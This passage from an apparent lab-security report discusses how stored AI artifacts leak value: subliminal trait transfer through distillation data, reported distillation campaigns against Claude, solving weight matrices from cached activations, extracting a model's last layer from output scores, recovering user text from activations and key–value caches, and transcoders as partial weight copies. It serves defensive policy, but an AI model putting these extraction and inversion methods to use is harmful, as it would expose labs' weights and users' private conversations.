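Checking a student's training data and removing anything objectionable may not be enough to make the student safe. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". The resulting data never mentioned cats, but students fine-tuned on it sometimes acquired the obsession. Asked for a favourite animal, one might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It occurred reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and they also demonstrated it with a 7-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

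In these experiments the teacher and student shared a starting model, and a short calculation shows why that could matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that slight fine-tuning has moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. For any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from θ₀ and takes one small training step to match those outputs moves its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

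$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the step can't take the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually takes the student some way towards it. The guarantee disappears if the student starts from other weights, because its outputs then respond to its weights differently. The calculation is only a partial explanation, since it assumes a fine-tuned teacher and a single small step. The cat-loving teacher had a special prompt and unchanged weights.

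It isn't clear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adapters, which would make students trained with full fine-tuning less susceptible. But the paper mainly studies open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to the GPT models.

The traits described here are preferences, so they are not evidence that a list of numbers can teach a student to make a pathogen. The risk is that a teacher with a hidden fault, or one trained to refuse nothing, passes on some of its behavior through data that looks harmless. This risk is greatest when a lab uses one variant of a model to train another of the same size. A smaller student should be less exposed, because it can't have the same starting weights as its teacher unless the lab made it by cutting down the larger model.

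Labs should therefore record the teacher and starting model of every student, and test the student's behaviour directly. If the teacher was a variant without refusals, clean training data is not enough to justify a lower protection tier for the student. Removing dangerous knowledge from the teacher before distilling is more promising, but labs would still need evidence that it works.

### Distillation through a public service

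Stored outputs matter partly because outsiders can use them, and rivals appear to have gone to great trouble to get them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the developers were mainly after Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

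The numbers Anthropic published in September were much larger. The daily averages below divide each total by the number of days, and for Alibaba and Moonshot they assume activity throughout the three months.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
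| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The exchange totals overstate how much text went into students, perhaps by a lot, because not every exchange added a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. But Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

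The American government supports the general accusation. In September 2026, a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens in total from American models since late 2024. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

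The best-documented reply came from the Chinese government, not the companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. They also complain that the advisory offered no evidence. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports the ministry's countercharge that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, wrote in June that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's request for comment. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of that,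 so the volumes are best read as one party's count.

### What an internal log adds

The accused companies spent months using thousands of accounts to try to collect a worse version of what a lab may keep in a single folder. Anthropic shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and several of the campaigns were aimed mostly at obtaining the original. Anthropic also blocks suspicious requests and bans accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that American agencies advise providers to go further, by varying their answers to suspected distillers or quietly switching them to weaker models. An internal log can contain the full reasoning without any of these protections.

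Logs from reinforcement learning are a particularly rich source of training data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million answers in total. It generated 16 answers to each question and used a program to grade them all. If they averaged 5,000 tokens (a guess), the collection would contain about 27 billion tokens and take up a little over 100 GB. Someone who stole it could pick out the correct answers and train a student on them immediately. DeepSeek did much the same to make R1, generating many answers and fine-tuning on the good ones.

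Internal logs may also come from models that outsiders can't query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. For such a model, stolen logs might be the only outputs a rival could train on.

Price is a useful guide to how much protection a file of outputs needs. At RAND's estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, ten billion tokens of ordinary answers from a released model cost less than $50,000 to generate. A provider charges more than its running costs and may ban a customer who buys that much for training, but a thief who takes such a file gains nothing extraordinary. Full reasoning, marked attempts, probability scores and the outputs of unreleased models are different because no customer can buy them. Files that contain them should start in the teacher's tier. A laboratory could then relax the controls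 for small samples, since a researcher who wants to read a thousand transcripts doesn't need five million.

A thief who lacks the computing power to train a student can still sell the file. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes purchased logs as the hardest part of the problem to stop.

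Some stored outputs would be dangerous if leaked, whether or not anyone trained a model on them. DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" to train a model that scores answers for safety. If a frontier laboratory keeps a similar collection, and the unsafe answers include working instructions for a weapon, the file needs strict controls even if it is far too small to train a student. Customer logs can expose private information. According to Anthropic, the conversations that Chinese companies relayed to Claude contained names, email addresses, internal code and live passwords. A laboratory's own records of its service presumably contain similar data.

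Many of these files don't have to exist for long. A laboratory that still has the teacher can regenerate the answers and scores by running the model again, so it has less reason to keep them than to keep a checkpoint, which it could replace only by repeating the training.

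## Activation caches and stored output scores

Researchers often have good reason to store activations rather than regenerate them by running the model on the same text again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. The stored files can be many times larger than the model, and some contain enough information to work out its weights.

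### What researchers and servers store

Researchers build the largest activation caches to train sparse dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries on Gemma 2, a family of Google models with public weights, using activation vectors from three places in each layer. At 32 bits per number, the vectors for eight billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 110 TB. The whole project stored over 20,000 TB. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110,000 TB of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, the follow-up to this project.

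Some research tools need matching vectors from several places in the model. A transcoder, for example, learns to imitate one part of a layer, so its training data must include that part's inputs and outputs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained cross-layer transcoders. These trace a computation through the whole model and need the inputs and outputs for every layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training them, puts the typical cache at several terabytes. Rounding the values to 8 bits and compressing the files made them up to 3.6 times smaller.

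Other teams avoid storing activations. *Llama Scope* (2024) generated them into a temporary buffer and refilled it as training used them up, because storing them would have taken 4,096 times as much space as storing the text.

Servers store activations for speed. To generate a token, a model's attention mechanism (the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens) uses two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. These don't change, so the server keeps them in a key–value cache instead of computing them again. If a model has 100 layers and each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, the cache takes about 410 KB per token at 16 bits per number, or 41 GB for a 100,000-token conversation.

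### Recovering a matrix from its inputs and outputs

Many steps inside a layer are linear, which means that the output is simply *y* = *Wx*, the weight matrix times the input. A thief who has enough inputs and outputs for the same step can compute *W* exactly. Suppose *W* is a 2 by 2 matrix and the caches contain these two pairs:

$$W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}$$

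If the top row of *W* is (*a*, *b*), then *a* + *b* = 2 and *a* + 2*b* = 1, so *b* = −1 and *a* = 3. If the bottom row is (*c*, *d*), then *c* + *d* = 6 and *c* + 2*d* = 10, so *d* = 4 and *c* = 2. Two pairs determine all four weights as long as the inputs are linearly independent. If the second input were (2, 2), its output would be (4, 12), twice the first output, and the thief would learn nothing new.

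For larger matrices, the thief puts the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*. Then *Y* = *WX*, and

$$W = YX^{+}, \qquad X^{+} = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here *X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *X*. If there are more pairs than necessary and no *W* fits them all exactly, the formula gives the *W* with the smallest total squared error, which is why the method is called least squares.

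An 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix can be recovered from cached activations, but this requires at least 8,192 independent inputs and their outputs. At 16 bits per value, these pairs take up 268 MB, while the matrix takes up 134 MB. A thief with a limited connection would therefore have to move twice as many bytes to steal the pairs as to copy the matrix. The pairs are also larger than the matrix for other shapes. Layers often have one matrix that makes vectors four times longer and another that shortens them again. At this width, each matrix takes up 537 MB, while the pairs take up at least 671 MB for the first and 2.7 GB for the second.

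This protects the laboratory only if the caches are behind the same egress limit as the weights. Otherwise, someone with access to a research cluster could solve for *W* there and send out only the matrix. For the invented model, whose vectors have 16,384 numbers, caches of a matrix's inputs and outputs for a billion tokens contain about 61,000 times the minimum number of pairs needed to solve for it, so a cluster that holds such caches for every matrix effectively holds a copy of the model.

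### How rounding affects recovery

Software rounds the numbers it stores, so a thief needs more pairs than the minimum. In the small example, the thief finds *b* by dividing the difference between the two outputs by the difference between the inputs' second numbers, which is 1. A rounding error of 0.01 in one output changes *b* by 0.01. If the second input were (1, 1.01), the thief would divide by 0.01, and the same error would change *b* by 1. Large sets of inputs usually vary almost as little in some directions.

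Extra pairs average the errors out. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and only the outputs have rounding errors, the typical error in a weight, relative to the weight's typical size, is about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-d}}$$

where *ε* is the rounding error relative to a typical output, *d* is the length of the inputs and *n* is the number of pairs. With 16,384 pairs for the 8,192-wide matrix, the weights are about as inaccurate as the outputs. Making them ten times more accurate takes about 830,000 pairs. Real activations are less convenient, because some directions vary much more than others and rounding errors in the inputs don't average out completely.

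Researchers may round cached activations heavily to save space. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, found that 4-bit storage could be good enough for training dictionaries if the software first rescaled each coordinate. The resulting dictionaries differed less from the original than a dictionary trained from a different random starting point did. That is a good reason to use 4 bits, but rounding doesn't secure a cache of a billion tokens.

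### Which caches contain matching pairs

A cache from one place in one layer contains only inputs or only outputs, so it isn't enough by itself to solve for *W*. The main exception is a cache from the very bottom of the model, where each token's vector is usually a row of a weight matrix. Together with the text, that cache reveals the row for every token in the text.

Two caches from neighbouring layers don't normally give linear pairs either, because a whole layer separates them, with attention and nonlinear functions in it. But several caches together can. In a simplified layer, the model adds two contributions to each token's vector, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network that processes each token separately:

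$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + Wz + m$$

Here *z* is attention's output before its final matrix *W*, and *m* is the feed-forward network's contribution. Lieberum and colleagues stored *z*, *m* and *r* for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Anyone with all three for the same tokens can subtract *r*<sub>before</sub> and *m* from *r*<sub>after</sub> to get *Wz*, and then solve for *W*. Gemma 2 also rescales attention's contribution before adding it, which introduces one unknown number per token but still leaves thousands of equations. Storing these values exposed no secrets because Gemma's weights are public. But a lab with a secret model could accidentally store all three if three researchers each cached one of *z*, *m* and *r*.

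Transcoder caches contain the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward network. Because the network has a nonlinear step between its matrices, the formula above can't separate the matrices unless the cache also contains the vectors in between.

This kind of recovery has already worked on real language models, though small ones. Some systems for private inference encrypt the linear steps but let the customer's computer perform the nonlinear ones unencrypted, because encrypting these is slow. The customer therefore sees the inputs and outputs of the linear steps. Developers tried to prevent weight recovery by shuffling the numbers in each vector into a new random order every time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, got around this by producing several almost identical vectors and matching the numbers that were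 closest in value. They then solved for the weights of two older models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1 in queries. The recovered rows and columns were in a different order from the originals, but the matrices did the same computation.

Unlike those attackers, a thief with a stored cache can't choose the inputs. But the thief doesn't have to work out the order of the vectors, because an ordinary research cache doesn't shuffle them.

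### What output scores reveal about the last layer

A model computes its scores by multiplying its final vector *h* by a matrix *W* that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Someone who has only the score vectors can recover part of *W* without knowing *h*.

Suppose *h* has only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. Each score vector is then some amount of the first column of *W* plus some amount of the second, so all the score vectors lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. With enough of them, an attacker can find the plane and conclude that the model's width is two. But many pairs of columns span the same plane. For any invertible matrix *G*,

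$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so *W* and *WG* explain the scores equally well. The attacker recovers the last layer up to this unknown change of coordinates.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used output scores to recover the hidden widths of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI's service showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but customers could raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five until they had reconstructed the scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct.

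| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Google's PaLM-2 service was also vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues noted that the attack cost a tenth as much when customers could adjust scores and see probabilities in the same request.

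A thief with an internal file of full scores can skip the reconstruction. The invented model has a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000, so slightly more than 16,384 score vectors would be enough. These vectors take up about 3.3 GB, as does the last layer. If the lab has also kept the final vectors *h* for the same tokens, the thief has input–output pairs and can compute *W* without the unknown *G*.

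Shortened lists of scores are much safer in this respect. For each token, a list of the 16 highest scores gives the thief 16 equations but also adds 16,384 unknowns, because the thief doesn't know *h*. A longer file therefore always adds more unknowns than equations.

Even a fully successful attack recovers only about 0.16% of the hypothetical model's trillion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past one layer, and no immediate practical consequences of losing that layer. A stronger reason to guard full output scores is that they are valuable data for training a student model.

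### Recovering text from activations

Activations may also reveal the text that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a model starts from random weights and is trained under standard conditions, the probability that two different texts produce exactly the same vector at the last token is zero. They also compared the vectors from 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found no duplicates.

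The SIPIT recovery method reconstructs a text one token at a time. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces the stored vector. The attacker then keeps that token and repeats the process for the second position, and so on. At each position, the attacker calculates which candidates look most promising and tries those first, which avoids testing most of the vocabulary.

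SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2's vectors, but each prompt was only 20 tokens long and took an average of 28 seconds on one chip. At that rate, a billion tokens would take about 44 years, so a thief with a large cache would probably decode only selected conversations, or train a faster but less exact decoder. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts tested on each of two larger models with 4-bit weights, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion. Nikolaou and colleagues left the effect of noisy or heavily rounded activations for later work.

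SIPIT requires the model's weights and the vectors for every position at one layer. A cache stolen from a secret model is therefore hard to read with this method until the model leaks or the laboratory publishes it, much as a stolen adapter is unusable until then. This matters most for caches of customer conversations, since many research caches come from ordinary training text, which is less sensitive.

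Full output scores can also reveal the input. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to them and cites earlier work in which trained models often recovered a prompt from the scores. Short lists of scores should reveal less. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the internal vectors as containing the most information about the input, and the top two scores as containing only slightly more than the generated text.

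### Reading a key–value cache

Key–value caches are a bigger privacy problem than most research caches, because they come from live conversations. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) says that services usually leave these caches unencrypted to avoid delays, and sometimes move them to less protected storage. The paper tests three attacks on 1,000 real chat inputs, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

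The first attack reverses the linear step that produced the keys or values. It works mainly on the first layer of older models, because many newer models shorten the vectors and discard some of the information. The second attack tries candidate tokens and compares the results with the cache, as SIPIT does. The third loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content."

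The table gives the similarity in meaning between the original and the recovered text, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the linear step | First layer's cache and exact weights | 1.00 for two models, 0.06 to 0.23 for three |
| Trying candidates, with thresholds tuned on known prompts | Any one layer's cache and exact weights | 0.98 to 1.00 |
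| The same, against a fine-tuned model | One layer's cache and the base model's weights | 0.89 first layer, 0.26 middle, 0.76 last |
| The same, with the weights of a separately trained model | One layer's cache | below 0.1 |
| Asking the model to repeat the text | All layers' caches and a working copy of the model | 0.58 on average |

Keeping the weights secret therefore helps protect customers' privacy, but keeping only the fine-tuning secret protects it only partially. Luo and colleagues propose scrambling the cache with secret matrices and a new random order for each block of tokens. In their tests, all three attacks then recovered only noise, and the scrambling usually increased response times by less than 1%. But similar schemes have a poor record, and this one needs independent attempts to break it.

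Other attacks need neither the weights nor the stored file. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that if a service reuses cached work between customers, an attacker can submit guesses and look for unusually fast replies, which suggest that someone else has sent the same text. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical where the service reuses only whole blocks of 16 tokens, since the attacker would have to guess all 16 at once. That seems right for random text, but less so for a standard form where only a name is unknown. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) also describes a hardware attack that recovered text with about 98% similarity without access to weights or activations. File permissions don't stop either kind of attack, so a laboratory has to address both in the design of its service.

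A key–value cache contains outputs of linear steps but not their inputs, so it isn't enough to recover the key and value matrices. A thief who also had a research cache of the vectors that went into attention for the same tokens could solve for both matrices.

### Training a copy on activations

A thief who can't solve for the weights might train a student to reproduce the teacher's activations as well as its answers. One common method adds a penalty for the distance between the two models' vectors at matching layers:

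$$\lVert h_T - P h_S \rVert^2$$

Here *h*<sub>T</sub> and *h*<sub>S</sub> are the vectors of teacher and student, and *P* is a matrix, learned during training, that converts between their widths.

A thief with matching inputs and outputs for every layer could train each layer separately, which could in principle require far less data than learning from text. In the invented model, 16,384 tokens are enough to determine a linear step exactly. If each layer has 10 billion weights and each token gives 16,384 equations, a whole layer would need at least about 610,000 tokens by a simple count. Nobody seems to have shown a training method that gets near that minimum for a large nonlinear layer, and the real requirement could be many times higher.

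The published evidence for an advantage is thin. In *DistillLens* (2026), matching the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher improved a 120-million-parameter student, but training was slower than with other methods that used fixed text. *Token Distillation* (2025) compared matching internal vectors with matching scores for the narrower task of teaching a model new vocabulary, and found no significant difference (averages of 64.6 and 64.5). *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses scores alone, on the grounds that this is effective and simpler. None of these experiments involves a frontier model or measures how many tokens of text one token of activations can replace.

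Recovered weights might help a student model more than activations do. Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer training images when they started from a classifier's real lower layers, and Li and colleagues suggest using their extracted matrices the same way. A thief with caches for only some layers could solve for those layers' matrices and train the rest.

Activation matching is unattractive to a thief behind an egress limit because activations take up so much space. In the invented model, one layer's vector for a token is about 8,000 times as large as the token's text, so 40 GB holds either ten billion tokens of answers or one layer's activations for 1.2 million tokens. To justify the space, each token's activations would have to be as useful for training a student as thousands of tokens of text. An insider who can train the student on the research cluster doesn't face that limit.

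### Controls for each kind of cache

A cache from one layer can usually have looser controls than the weights if the source text isn't sensitive. The lab should record the tokens and the part of the model each cache came from, so staff can check whether a new cache would complete a set of input-output pairs for part of the model. The check has to cover everything one account can open, including old caches.

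Caches need the same controls as the weights if they contain both the inputs and outputs of the same linear step, or if someone could compute such pairs from them by subtraction. Transcoder caches also need these controls, at least until someone has tested how well a thief could train replacement layers on them. If researchers can't work under these controls, they can generate the vectors into a temporary buffer, but they then have to rerun the model for each experiment.

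Key–value caches need at least as much protection as the conversations they come from, and the server should delete them once they are no longer needed. Researchers who want to study a cache should generate it from test prompts.

Full output scores should stay in the same security tier as the teacher model. If a project can use the 16 highest scores instead, giving it only those avoids exposing the teacher's last layer, although a rival could still train a student model on them.

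## Sparse dictionaries, transcoders and probes

The sparse dictionaries that researchers train on activation caches are usually much smaller than the caches. A dictionary describes a layer's activations but not how the model computes them. A transcoder approximates part of that computation, so it is more like the weights than a dictionary is.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual way to make a dictionary is to train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, then uses the list to build an approximate copy of the vector, *x̂*:

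$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the few active features in proportion to their strengths. In the basic version that McDougall and colleagues describe, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

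where the first term is the reconstruction error, ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Suppose *x* is (3.1, 4) and λ is 0.1. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) can copy the vector exactly with strengths of 3.1 and 4, at a cost of 0.2 for two active features. A single feature (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5 gives (3, 4), at a cost of 0.01 for the error and 0.1 for the feature. The single feature is cheaper, so training favours it.

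For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues replaced the second term with a penalty for deviating from a target number of active features, and added another for features that are active very often. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used no penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their σ keeps only the *k* largest strengths, so training only has to minimise the error.

A dictionary can't produce text by itself. It takes a vector that only the model can compute and returns an approximate copy of it. To get text, someone has to run the model up to the layer that produces the vector, pass the vector through the dictionary, and run the model's remaining layers on the copy.

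Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from a GPT-4 layer five-sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's copies, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. This figure measures how much the errors in the copies harmed the result, not how much of GPT-4 the dictionary contains, because all of GPT-4's layers were still running.

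### What a stolen dictionary is worth

A dictionary with one million features for a model whose vectors have 8,192 numbers contains two matrices of 8.2 billion numbers each, which together take up 33 GB at 16 bits. A set of dictionaries can't generate text, but it can be larger than the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release by Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a dictionary of about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Together they contain more than 50 billion numbers, about twice as many as the model.

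A stolen dictionary is very little help in rebuilding a secret model. It reveals the length of the model's activation vectors, since every feature's direction has that many numbers. It also reveals which directions the model uses at one point in its computation, but in coordinates that don't carry over to a separately trained model.

A dictionary is more useful to someone who has the model. *Qwen-Scope* describes using features during fine-tuning to stop models from switching into the wrong language, which reduced unwanted switching by over half in most tests. But someone who has the model can also train a new dictionary, so stealing one saves only the cost of training it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) estimates that training cross-layer transcoders, which are more expensive than ordinary dictionaries, would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a 2-billion-parameter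 model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $600 and $12,000. Training a dictionary for a frontier model would cost much more, but probably still far less than training the model itself.

A dictionary for one layer can therefore usually have looser controls than the weights. Stored feature strengths need more care, because anyone who also has the dictionary can use them to compute approximate activation vectors. If 100 features are active on each token and each takes six bytes to record, the strengths take up 600 bytes per token, compared with 33 KB for the invented model's original vector. Together, the strengths and the dictionary amount to a compressed activation cache and need the same controls as the original cache.

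### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an autoencoder, but it learns a different task. Its input is the vector that enters a layer's feed-forward network, and it learns to predict the network's output *y*:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises the difference between *y* and *ŷ*, again with few features active. An ideal transcoder would do the same job as the feed-forward network, whereas an ideal autoencoder would return its input unchanged, which is of no use to a thief. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes a transcoder as a wider version of the original network in which fewer units are active at once.

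In a standard layer with vectors of length *d*, attention has four matrices of *d*² weights each, and the feed-forward network has two matrices of 4*d*² weights each. Feed-forward networks therefore hold two-thirds of the layers' weights, and transcoders for every layer imitate all of these networks.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the vector at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer so far:

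$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *a* is the list of feature strengths at layer ℓ′. The extra decoders make the files very large. If the invented model had 30 million features spread across its hundred layers, then at 16 bits ordinary transcoders would take up about 2 TB and cross-layer transcoders about 51 TB. An egress limit set for the final weights would catch either file.

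### How well a replacement model works

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward networks in an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder that has 10 million features. This "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

The test was fairly hard. To leave out easy tokens, the researchers included only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Every mismatch was therefore a mistake by the replacement model. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, so a replacement model for Haiku might well have done worse.

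Easier tests can give much higher scores. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's choice 98.7% of the time. The models and prompts differed too much for a direct comparison, so a laboratory would have to test its own transcoders.

The transcoder replaced only the feed-forward networks, so the replacement model still needed the original's attention layers, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns the final vectors into scores. A thief who has only the transcoder would have to train these missing parts. If the thief could also steal them from a checkpoint, even without its feed-forward networks, they could be combined with transcoders to get a damaged but working model.

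Ameisen and colleagues also describe a "local" replacement model that matches the original exactly on a given prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the method adds error terms to make up for whatever the transcoders miss. Computing these terms requires running the original model on the prompt, so a thief without the model can't use the method.

### Do transcoders contain the original weights?

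Some transcoder features resemble individual neurons in the original network. A neuron in a feed-forward network has one set of weights that determines when it activates and another that determines what it adds to the output. A transcoder feature's encoder and decoder do the same two jobs, respectively. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared features with neurons in one layer of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. With 32,000 features, 78% of the neurons had at least one close match. The share rose to 93% with 256,000 features and was no higher with a million.

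A close match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for random vectors with this many dimensions, so 0.7 is far too high to be a coincidence. But it is far from a copy of the weights, because a vector with a similarity of 0.7 to the true one differs from it by at least 71% of the true vector's length. Matches were rare in the early layers, and features that didn't match a neuron varied more from one training run to the next.

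A thief might still use these features as a starting point for training new feed-forward networks. No published study seems to have measured how much a dictionary or transcoder reduces the cost of rebuilding a model. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) says in its appendix that interpretability methods could in principle help with reverse engineering, but gives no estimate. The 0.005 saving assumed earlier for a stolen dictionary is therefore still a guess, and no experiment supports using the same figure for transcoders.

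A lab could use one of its own small models to measure how much computing a thief would save by having the transcoders. It would give one team the model's transcoders and another team nothing, then compare how much computing each needs to train a new model that matches the original's performance. Until someone has done this at several model sizes, a full set of transcoders for a secret model should stay in the same security tier as the weights. A transcoder for one layer is much less useful to a thief, so it could have looser controls if no single account can collect the whole set.

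Some interpretability research produces complete models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training a model in which most weights are zero so that its computations are easier to follow. Researchers can also start from an existing ordinary model and train the sparse model together with matrices, called bridges, that convert one model's vectors into the other's. The sparse model can generate text, so a laboratory should treat it as a distilled student and keep it in the original model's tier until tests show what it can do.

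### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations, such as whether the text is about medicine. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector *h* by a list of weights *w* and converts the result to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

For the invented model, *w* has 16,384 numbers and takes up 33 KB. A steering vector *d* is the same size, but it changes the model's behaviour instead of measuring something. While the model runs, the software replaces *h* with

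$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where α sets the strength of the change and can be negative. *Qwen-Scope* gives two examples. One Qwen model had inserted Chinese text into an answer to an English prompt, and suppressing a Chinese-language feature removed it. Strengthening another feature made a model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

A probe or steering vector works only with the model it was made for or a close relative, and someone who has the model can usually make new ones easily. Steering is also a poor way to add capability. The Qwen team tried using it to produce better answers for reinforcement learning, but found that it couldn't produce correct answers to problems that needed several precise steps of reasoning. Most research probes and steering vectors therefore need few controls if their training examples aren't sensitive.

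A probe that serves as a live safeguard needs much stricter controls, because someone who can study a safeguard may find it easier to evade. *Qwen-Scope* suggests using dictionary features, together with probes, to watch for deception and other risks that may not be visible in a model's output. If a laboratory's safeguard relies on a dictionary feature, the dictionary and the feature's label need the same protection as a live probe. An egress limit won't stop someone from copying out a 33 KB file, so the laboratory has to limit who can open it.

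### Feature descriptions and example texts

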